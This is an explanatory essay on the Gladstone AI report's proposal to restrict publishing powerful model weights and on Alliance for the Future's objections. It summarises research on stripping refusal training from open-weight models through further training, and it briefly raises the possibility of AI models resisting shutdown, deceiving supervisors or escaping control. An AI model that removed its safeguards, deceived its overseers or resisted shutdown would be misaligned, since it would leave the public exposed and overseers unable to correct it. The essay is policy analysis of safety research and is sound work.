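# The Gladstone AI Report's Proposal to Outlaw Publishing Powerful Model Weights, and the Alliance for the Future's Objection

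## What the report proposed for open-weight models

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person American company that briefs government officials on artificial intelligence, released an action plan it had written under a State Department contract. The plan proposed that the government consider outlawing the publication of weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for powerful AI models, with jail as a possible penalty. Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit then led by Brian Chau, opposes such rules as overreach that would harm innovation.

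### Weights, open models and training compute

A model's weights are billions of numbers set by training. A computer feeds the model text, checks how well the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, roughly three quarters of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops and keeps the weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own hardware, or train it further to change how it behaves.

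Developers decide who gets a copy of a model's weights. In July 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA described weights as "widely available" when users can download them from the internet or get them by other means. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all released models this way, though not always their most advanced ones. Such a model is usually called "open-weight", but the Gladstone report uses "open-access" and the press often uses "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or a paid connection, where it can filter requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer has none of those controls over the copies.

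Lawmakers who want to regulate some models and leave others alone need a way to sort them. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several candidates, among them test scores, revenue and number of users, before turning to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) that go into training. Compute has the practical merit that a developer can work it out before training starts. A standard approximation is

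compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where "parameters" is the number of weights. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times more computing.

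### Who wrote the plan, and for whom

The plan has three authors: Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer and the lead author; his brother Jeremie Harris, the chief executive; and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which broke the story, the brothers had been briefing officials since 2021. The officials tended to agree that the risks were serious but say that another office was responsible for them. In late 2021 the company found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the Bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract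 in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people. According to *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), these included officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts, AI safety organisations and contacts inside the leading AI companies. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024. The public release followed on 11 March, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*.

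The press usually called the report "government-commissioned", which is accurate but can suggest more official backing than the plan had. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the authors are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris said that the department had wanted a neutral source of technical analysis and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding. Beall had by then left the company to found a super PAC, a type of American political fundraising committee, to campaign for AI safety legislation. It launched on the day the plan came out, a coincidence the reporter found odd. Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that the authors had met stiff resistance behind the scenes to printing words such as "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial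 general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people across the board).

The plan has five "lines of effort." The first is a set of interim safeguards that the executive branch could impose within one to three years, including controls on the supply of AI chips and an observatory to track the field. The second would train officials and prepare contingency plans. The third would fund technical safety research and standards. The fourth, with a timeframe of four years or more, would have Congress create a permanent regulator and establish civil and criminal liability. The fifth would write the same safeguards into international law and set up an international agency to verify them.

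### What would have bound open weights

The Gladstone report's executive summary mentions open-access models only once, in a list of difficulties, as a part of the AI supply chain especially likely to spread. The measures that would restrict them are in the full plan, mostly in the fourth line of effort, and the report recommends some more firmly than others.

Two of the report's proposals are outright recommendations. According to TIME, the report said that Congress should make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that a new federal agency should require frontier AI companies to get permission before training and deploying models above a lower threshold. The agency would be called the Frontier AI Systems Administration and would have the power to write rules and grant licences.

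The Gladstone AI report recommends that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with violations possibly punishable by jail. Read strictly, this stops short of recommending a ban, but Edouard Harris did not stress that distinction when TIME asked him about it. He called the measure "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways around it. They were persuaded because anyone holding the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after release.

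The verb matters less than it seems to, because the licensing scheme would have closed off publication for the stronger models anyway. To show how licensing might work, the authors sketched four tiers:

- **Tier 1**, below 10^23 FLOP. These models fall outside the scheme's main controls, and nothing in it would stop a developer from publishing the weights.
- **Tier 2**, from 10^23 FLOP. The developer must test the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics.
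- **Tier 3**, from 10^24 FLOP, or with a score of 70% on MMLU whatever the compute. The developer needs a licence and must protect the weights. The plan treats a leak at this level as irreversible and as a possible national security risk.
- **Tier 4**, from 10^25 FLOP. Nobody may train such a model for now, because of the risk of losing control of it.

Tier 3 requires developers to stop their weights from leaking, which they can hardly do while offering them for download. It therefore works as a ban on open weights even if the authorities decide against an explicit one.

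The plan's treatment of Tier 2 is less clear and depends largely on its liability proposals. The plan proposed that people who create AI systems should owe a duty of care, enforceable in civil courts. They would have to prevent inadvertent harm, prevent the system from breaking into other people's systems, maintain security against unauthorised use, and safeguard the configuration of advanced models, including their weights. Someone who publishes a Tier 2 model gives up most of the means of meeting that duty. A developer could volunteer for Tier 3 treatment to gain protection against strict liability, which is liability for harm regardless of how careful one was. But Tier 3 requires guarding the weights, so this option would not help a developer who wants to publish them. An open release in Tier 2 might well have been lawful, but it would have carried an open-ended legal risk.

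The report also recommended a criminal regime, including prison, alongside a civil one. The executive summary says only that the criminal regime "could include" rules on culpability for accidents and weaponization (the report's term for deliberate use of AI in catastrophic attacks) at every level of the supply chain. The full plan proposes felonies for developers who continue in defiance of the regulator or breach the conditions under which they may operate. *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (Stability AI, 2024), a submission to the US government written the same month, described expedited criminal proceedings against those who develop or distribute models in the regulated classes without a licence. Stability AI publishes open models and had an interest in the outcome, but its description fits what else is known about the scheme.

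Under the report's proposals, people could have been jailed for training or distributing a licensable model without a licence, ignoring an order to stop, or breaking licence conditions. If the authorities had gone ahead with the explicit ban, people could also have been jailed for publishing the weights of a powerful model. Even without that ban, a person who put an unlicensed Tier 3 model on a public website could have been prosecuted under the licensing rules. The report does not list ordinary users who download a model among the offenders, although its phrase about every level of the supply chain would allow them to be added.

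Under the proposal, the regulator could also act in an emergency by suspending licences, ordering a company to halt particular activities or take precautions, and, in an extreme case, imposing a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. These emergency powers suit closed models much better than open ones, because a company can switch off its own servers but not other people's copies. The regulator could also explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. TIME reported that the authors conceded this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable. This measure concerns papers and methods, and a government could adopt or drop it without changing the rules on weights.

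These measures might not have had to wait four years for Congress. The interim safeguards in the first line of effort are largely a temporary version of the same system, based on existing statutes such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Gladstone report acknowledged that those statutes might not cover the safeguards, and proposed asking companies to comply voluntarily if they didn't.

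### Three Llama models under the example tiers

The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* pointed out at the time that such rules would most obviously affect Meta, which was about to release its Llama 3 models with open weights. Meta has published the parameter and token counts for its main models, so the formula above is enough to work out where they would fall under the rules.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Example tier |
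| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 |

Llama 2 70B, which had been public for eight months when the plan appeared, narrowly stays in Tier 2. About 20% more training data would have taken it past 10^24 FLOP, and its MMLU score, 68.9% by Meta's figures, is just below the 70% threshold. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters but falls in Tier 3, only because Meta trained it on more than seven times as much text. Meta would have needed a licence to train it and could not have published it. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the Tier 4 threshold almost fourfold, so under the example rules Meta could not have trained or released it.

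Whether the ban would have covered Llama 3.1 405B depends on which description of the ban is right. Stability AI put the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which matches the tiers above. TIME described the example threshold as just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Gemini, then the strongest models of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI has never published its figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the Tier 4 boundary. By that estimate, a ban at 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, which conflicts with TIME's description. If TIME's description is the better one, Llama 3.1 405B is close to the threshold and possibly under it, so Meta could perhaps have trained it with a licence. Under either description, Meta could not have published the weights.

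The MMLU test covers much smaller models. Google's Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model released in June 2024, runs on a good home computer. It took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, half as much as Llama 2 70B, and scored 71.3%. Its training compute puts it in Tier 2, but its MMLU score moves it up to Tier 3. Stability AI counted at least about 250 open models that already met the 70% mark in March 2024. Most were probably variants that outside developers had made by further training a few base models, so the licensing rule would have applied to hobbyists and small firms as well as Meta.

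Developers can also easily manipulate a score. The plan itself warns regulators against relying on safety tests, The Decoder reported, because developers who know the questions can tune a model to pass. MMLU's questions are public, and a developer who wanted to stay in Tier 2 would have had good reason to aim for 69%. Holding down a score is much easier than hiding how much compute a model used.

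### The dispute over the numbers

One of the most thorough responses came from a reviewer who accepted most of the plan. He thought tiers were the only sane way to run such a regime, but that the report set every threshold far too low. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would by outside estimates fall in Tier 3, yet he doubted that a leak of its weights would do much harm and expected better models to make it irrelevant within a year. He thought the ban at 10^25 was worse, because GPT-4 and Gemini already existed and the government would have had to either force their withdrawal or leave their owners with a permanent monopoly. He wanted Tier 2 to begin at 10^24 and Tier 3 no lower than 10^25, more realistically at 10^26. He could not imagine a sensible proposal for an outright ban below 10^27, and he expected 10^28.

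Those changes would have changed the result for open weights. If Tier 3 started at 10^26, all three Llama models would fall below it on compute, and none would have to keep its weights private. Only the 405-billion-parameter model would be in Tier 3 if the threshold were 10^25.

The law at the time was also much less strict than the example regime. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act required notification and testing from 10^25, as Stability AI noted in its submission. The example regime would have banned training at the threshold where the EU began to require testing. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the United States was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs, because its policy was to attach transparency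 and other requirements to compute thresholds, not to forbid anything above them.

Edouard Harris replied to the reviewer that the thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of limits from the plan's principles. He said the field was moving so quickly that any fixed number might be out of date within months, which was also why the plan gave the agency wide freedom to set its own. He added that the same correction applied to most of the commentary by Ben Brooks, then Stability AI's head of public policy. The reviewer accepted the correction and apologized for the oversight. But he thought the warning needed to appear wherever a reader might see the numbers out of context, and that people would treat them as proposals even then. He said they would be partly right, since a sensible author picks as an example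 the figure he would choose if he had to choose today.

Harris is right about the status of the numbers. The executive summary says that regulators should set and update their own thresholds, and TIME reported that the agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated or lower it if dangerous capabilities were discovered. It is therefore inaccurate to write that Gladstone recommended banning models above 10^25 FLOP.

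The reviewer still has a point, because the numbers were not arbitrary. Harris and colleagues use an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Their example regime aims for eighteen months for a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions. Performing 2.1 × 10^25 operations in that time requires about 4.4 × 10^17 per second, roughly what 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver at 40% of their rated speed. A government would have to keep unlicensed actors below roughly that much hardware, and further below it if they had better training methods. Looser limits would require accepting a shorter warning time or more optimistic assumptions. Open weights fit badly into this scheme wherever the limits are set, because anyone who can download a GPT-4 equivalent can have one without spending eighteen months training it.

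Efficiency gains complicate any fixed compute threshold. In a passage quoted by TIME, the Gladstone AI report says that "more AI capabilities become available for less total compute" as algorithms improve, and that compute limits could eventually become impractical. In one small example, Gemma 2 9B outscored Llama 2 70B within a year on half the compute. A threshold that stays at 10^26 admits more capable models every year, so a regulator who wanted to hold the permitted level of capability steady would have to keep lowering it, eventually to the reviewer's rejected numbers.

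## Why the authors thought published weights were dangerous

Edouard Harris was not hostile to open models as such. He told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world", and he told VentureBeat that experimenting with open models has benefits for safety and security. But he thought that the risks of open access come to outweigh the rewards as models grow more powerful. His reasons are scattered over the plan and the interviews. Put in order, they come to five premises and a conclusion:

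1. AI models may soon make catastrophic attacks possible, or escape their developers' control.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo a publication.
4. Tests before release cannot show what other people will later be able to make the model do.
5. The law offers no good way to hold a publisher liable for a stranger's misuse.

Therefore the government has to stop the publication of powerful models' weights beforehand.

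The first four premises depend on one another. If no model could cause a catastrophe, it would matter little how easily people can remove safeguards, and if a developer could recall a bad release, the government could wait to see whether a model caused harm before acting. The point about liability rules out a milder alternative, in which publishers weigh the risks themselves because victims could sue them.

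### Catastrophic attacks and loss of control

In VentureBeat's summary, weaponization includes AI systems that find unknown software flaws by themselves, run disinformation campaigns or design biological weapons. Loss of control would involve models of roughly human ability or above. Such a model might resist being switched off or deceive its supervisors, because more power helps with almost any goal. Harris and colleagues counted anything up to human extinction as catastrophic, and admitted that the timescale and degree of risk were highly uncertain.

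Public weights help attackers because no developer is watching how the model is used. Public weights are less clearly linked to loss of control, since a model could also escape from a company that guards its weights. The reviewer who found the plan's thresholds far too low thought the authors had missed one link, which is that people may give up control on purpose, for profit, as a joke, or because they believe an AI deserves to be free. With public weights, anyone with enough hardware could do that.

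The same reviewer accepted the authors' picture of the danger, but he had already believed it, and he thought the report would not persuade an informed sceptic. From about two hundred conversations, the authors presented three worried accounts from inside the labs, one of which described a leading lab testing new autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls. A sceptic could reasonably assume these accounts came from the three most worried people. The reviewer wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their own lab unprepared. The authors said they had to rely on theory about loss of control because they lacked direct evidence either way.

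In the Gladstone report, lab insiders put the chance of AI causing "global and irreversible" effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The reviewer wondered whether a swung election would count as such an effect. The year passed without an AI catastrophe, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, because even a 20% chance of catastrophe leaves an 80% chance of none.

Better evidence on weaponization came later. In July 2024, *Public Safety*, a chapter of the telecommunications agency NTIA's report on open weights, stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. A year later, some developers were no longer willing to say so. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High"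 capability in biology and chemistry, a label that in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could give similar help. Both companies acted as a precaution and had not shown that a novice could succeed.

The change took longer for hacking. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged that the best models were still well below expert attackers. By December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its warning concerns frontier models, most of which are closed, but open models tend to follow within a year. The claim about weaponization is therefore much better supported now than when the authors made it.

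### How easily users can remove safeguards

Harris was right about the cost. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without making the model noticeably worse. People can also jailbreak closed models, meaning trick them into answering requests they should refuse, but NTIA found that the remedies a closed model's developer can use do not work reliably once the weights are public.

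OpenAI confirmed that the safeguards on its own model could be removed. Before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, Wallace and colleagues made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI has better tools than most attackers, but outsiders had already posted "uncensored" copies of many earlier open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can even weaken safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage.

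Developers train refusals into a model that already knows the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that material out from the start by screening the training text for biology that might help a weapons maker. The strict version of their filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A more selective version used a small model to judge which flagged documents to remove. The screening took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and found no loss of ability in other subjects.

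To test whether the filtering would last, they trained the models further on text meant to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues did not think this was a large amount in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected attackers to have more trouble getting good data, since the comparatively harmless research collection used in the test had cost its makers over $200,000.

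The method has limits that matter to anyone hoping to use it to avoid a ban. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, although a person who can find that information has less need of the model. None of the defences tested withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small. By the usual formula, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well within the plan's unrestricted Tier 1. NTIA recorded a less encouraging case. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model for biological design, outsiders had trained it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

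Filtering only part of the dangerous material out of a model's training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological text in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute still rate careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open models, along with audits that have full access to the model. Data selection would probably work less well against hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

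So Harris's claim holds for safeguards that teach a model to refuse. Adding knowledge that a model never acquired takes more work than removing those safeguards, and a regulator could in principle let a developer publish the weights on condition that it had left that knowledge out.

### Publication is permanent

Harris told VentureBeat that if someone adapts a published model into a weapon, "you can't take it back". Nobody in the debate seriously contests this. NTIA agreed that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees.

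Developers have a reason to wait before publishing a model's weights, because they can always publish later but can't take the weights back once they are out. This argument is not enough on its own, since it applies equally to a harmless model that runs on a phone. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, which is why the authors also wanted stronger security at the labs.

Permanence matters less if a model soon becomes obsolete, as the reviewer expected GPT-3.5 to. But old weights can also gain abilities. A commenter under the forum post *we have no plan for preventing loss of control in open* gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B. When Meta published it in July 2024, outsiders could not yet turn it into a strong reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Months later they could have, and it would have become the best open reasoning model if the Chinese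 company DeepSeek had not published R1, which was already good enough and much cheaper to run. The commenter concluded that policy should be based on training compute and how well a model predicts text, because the abilities people can draw out of a model will change after release. This supports something like the plan's compute tiers, though not necessarily the specific numbers.

### What tests before release can show

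Harris and colleagues argued that a model's good record behind a company's filters is weak evidence of how it will behave once anyone can alter it. Harris told VentureBeat that the government needed to understand how dangerous someone could make an open model, and that "no one knows how to do this currently". He wanted controls in the meantime, so that open releases could continue safely later. On this account, better tests would weaken the case for a ban.

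Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attempted such a test in 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which doesn't show what an altered version would do. The OpenAI team instead altered gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

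The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On separate tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, it roughly matched o3 and scored some 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The altered model answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

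The hacking results were poorer. Extra training brought little improvement, and the model did no better than o3 on any test. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools or giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts might suit someone searching public code for flaws but would be hard to hide on a live system. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the altered model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI published the weights.

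This was a much better test than a count of refusals, though a company was judging its own release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and their software tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They had not given the rival open models the same treatment, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. The result could cover only the methods of August 2025, so it would not have caught a later change like the one that made Llama 3.1 405B more useful after its release.

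According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate an open model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and recommends fixed triggers for retesting. If an open model does badly on a retest, its developer can warn the public but cannot withdraw the weights. Harris's statement that nobody knew how to make such estimates is out of date, but his underlying worry still applies, because a rich developer can estimate what attackers could do with a model today but has no comparable way to estimate what they could do in two years.

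### Liability for a stranger's misuse

The plan also argued that existing law could not hold a model's creator responsible for harm done by a malicious user of open weights. Licence terms are a poor substitute for legal responsibility. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese users allegedly adapted for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

The gap in liability is the weakest of the five reasons for a ban, because Congress could make publishers liable, as the authors themselves proposed. They thought liability might not be enough on its own, which is understandable, since no company could pay for a catastrophe and damages beyond the point of bankruptcy add no deterrence. The reviewer noted that they had not considered compulsory insurance, an idea he associated with the economist Robin Hanson. An insurer would have to price a release in advance, which would require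 the same tests of worst-case behaviour that nobody yet trusts. But it could charge more for the uncertainty, whereas a regulator can only allow or forbid the release. The reviewer also thought the gap would matter only when models became so capable that giving them to malicious people was irresponsible, which he believed was not yet true in 2024.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

None of the five premises mentions what an attacker could do without the open model. Researchers call the difference marginal risk:

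marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term includes everything else an attacker could use, such as search engines, jailbroken closed models and existing open models. If those offer the same help, one more release adds little risk, even if the help is dangerous. The reviewer made a similar point about the plan, arguing that the existence of a stronger open model is better evidence that a new release is safe than the new model's good record as a closed product.

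NTIA built its July 2024 report around this comparison. It found the added risk unclear for biological and chemical weapons, because designing a weapon may not be the hardest part. Somebody still has to obtain the materials and make the weapon in a laboratory. For hacking, it noted that attackers already had free tools and might not bother to replace them, and it expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and similar deception. It also counted benefits, such as letting a firm run an open defensive model on sensitive data without sending the data to another company, and letting outside researchers look for faults the developer missed.

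NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions on weights or to rule out future ones. A ban would have cut off much of the research needed to settle the question. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible actions included licensing before release and a ban on sharing weights.

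NTIA's position was closer to the Gladstone report's than their conclusions suggest. NTIA accepted that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, and it wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. They disagreed about the burden of proof. NTIA thought that restrictions would heavily burden open development and should require significant evidence of risk, while Harris and colleagues wanted a wide margin of safety because the risks were severe and uncertain. One weakness in NTIA's position is that it relied on close monitoring, which NTIA admitted the government did not have the capacity to do.

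Marginal risk can also mislead when small increases add up over successive releases. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and said developers should consider absolute risk too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning.

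Two years after NTIA asked for evidence, there is still little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says most evaluations don't systematically compare open models with the alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open weights as still unknown. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. That record provides some evidence about past models but very little about stronger ones.

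### Attacks with open models in 2026

The clearest evidence of misuse so far concerns hacking. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were using software originally built for security professionals, who break into their clients' systems to find weak points. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

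The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that a typical attacker could already have done the same things without them. The attacks were noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

This is some evidence that open weights add to the danger, though it falls far short of the catastrophe in the authors' argument. In 2024 NTIA doubted that hackers would find it worthwhile to change their methods, but by late 2026 many had. NTIA also considered that open models might increase the number of attacks until law enforcement could not keep up. The British account fits that possibility better than the fear of wholly new kinds of attack.

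*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that harm of this sort does not justify a ban in advance. Hacking might cost billions of dollars, but society could absorb the damage, treat it as a warning, and respond, perhaps by banning open weights. A superintelligent system would be clever enough not to give such a warning. The reasoning is sound for losses that people can repair, though a later ban would leave the models that had caused the damage in circulation. It is less reassuring for a biological attack, where the first success might kill a great many people.

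The NCSC's findings also don't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights. Some attackers used open models and others bought illicit access to closed ones, but the agency did not say how many were in each group. If resellers could have supplied all the attackers, a ban on publishing weights would have raised the attackers' costs without preventing many of the attacks.

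## Alliance for the Future's objection and the authors' replies

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) focuses instead on whom the law should punish and who gains when a government issues licences. The group launched in Washington in early 2024, around the time Gladstone released its plan. According to AFTF's *About Us*, its chairman is Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who runs an AI start-up. The board also includes Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, who heads the AI hardware company Extropic and founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer, was executive director at the launch and has since left. He described AFTF as more practical than Verdon's movement.

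Neither Chau nor Alliance for the Future (AFTF) appears to have published a response to the Gladstone plan, so their objection has to be inferred from AFTF's manifesto, which does not mention Gladstone, and from the group's later papers. AFTF would almost certainly oppose the plan, which centres on a new agency with licensing powers, because the manifesto opposes new agencies and licensing schemes that lock out competitors. The group later opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and celebrated when the governor vetoed it. AFTF does not reject every federal rule, however. In *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects*, it asked the federal government for national standards to replace a patchwork of state AI laws.

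### Punishing misuse instead of the tool

AFTF wants the law to ban harmful acts, such as fraud and identity theft, whatever tool the criminal uses, and to leave the technology alone. If someone writes a program in the language C++ to defraud people, the courts punish that person, not other C++ programmers. Likewise, nobody prosecutes the inventor of email when someone uses it to run a scam.

The argument is good for crimes like these, because the police can investigate, the threat of prison deters some offenders, and a court can order compensation. Chau did not treat the principle as absolute. He told an interviewer around the time of the launch that he was weighing drawbacks against benefits and could accept a law that caught bad actors while doing negligible harm to ordinary users.

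The Gladstone authors reply that some harm comes too fast and is too large for punishment to matter. Once someone has turned a published model into a weapon, Edouard Harris told TIME, "all you can do is just take the damage." His brother Jeremie said that they had grown up with and loved the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things," but that it stops applying when the possible damage is so great. Prison is a poor deterrent for a foreign intelligence service or for someone who expects to die in the attack, and courts cannot compensate people who have been killed.

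American law already departs from AFTF's principle for some dangerous technologies. The manifesto lists aeroplanes and vaccines among inventions that people once wanted to stop, yet both normally need a federal agency's approval before the public can use them. Mark and Scher (2025), who both work for organisations concerned with AI catastrophe, use those approval systems as models for AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They also use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. AFTF treats nuclear power as a warning. It wrongly describes nuclear energy as banned in the United States, which has more than ninety working reactors, but companies have built very few new ones in recent decades, partly because of licensing. The example supports AFTF's fear that a crackdown is hard to undo, but not the idea that the law should always wait for misuse.

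The main disagreement is over whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting before there are signs of one. AFTF doubts it. In a later paper, it argues that AI research progresses continuously, with slowly diminishing returns, and disputes the theory that AI could improve itself almost without limit within weeks. If progress is gradual, society has time to see a danger coming. That is somewhat reassuring about loss of control, but less so about weaponization, where Britain's cyber agency has since described a "major step change" in what models can do for attackers.

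### Whether the government could license AI

According to AFTF, artificial intelligence is "a process, not an object." It covers everything from ChatGPT to a method one engineer could write in a night, and companies use it in farming, medicine and construction. AFTF argues that licensing it would be like licensing statistics. Officials would have to enter almost every business in the country and decide what software the staff may download and what formulas they may write down. AFTF calls this completely infeasible.

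The Gladstone plan would require licences only for training and deploying models above a threshold, and most companies that use AI never train such a model. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that "highly targeted" measures could put the smallest possible burden on industry. Harris and colleagues define frontier labs as organisations that build cutting-edge general-purpose models and may be heading for AGI, and give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples.

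The authors' illustration makes that reply less convincing, since its exam threshold would have covered hundreds of open models. A higher threshold would solve the problem only for a while, because each year more developers can afford to exceed any fixed threshold. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), which called the thresholds far too low, pointed out that if the law limits compute, researchers will work harder to get more out of less of it, making compute a worse measure of danger.

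Mark and Scher support licensing but warn that federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, because under the "major questions" doctrine the courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic or political importance. That would be a problem for the plan's interim safeguards, which were supposed to rest on existing statutes.

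Mowshowitz argued that letting dangerous models spread freely could lead to the intrusive government AFTF feared. A government that wanted to contain even ordinary harms would then have to control every device able to run or retrain one of these models, he argued, while licensing a few very large training runs would leave most people alone. He assumes that the government would try to contain the harm instead of living with it, which seems fair after a serious attack.

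The United States began something like a trial in June 2026, when the Trump administration signed Executive Order 14409, which Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the order, security agencies must build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. Within weeks the government had used the arrangement to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

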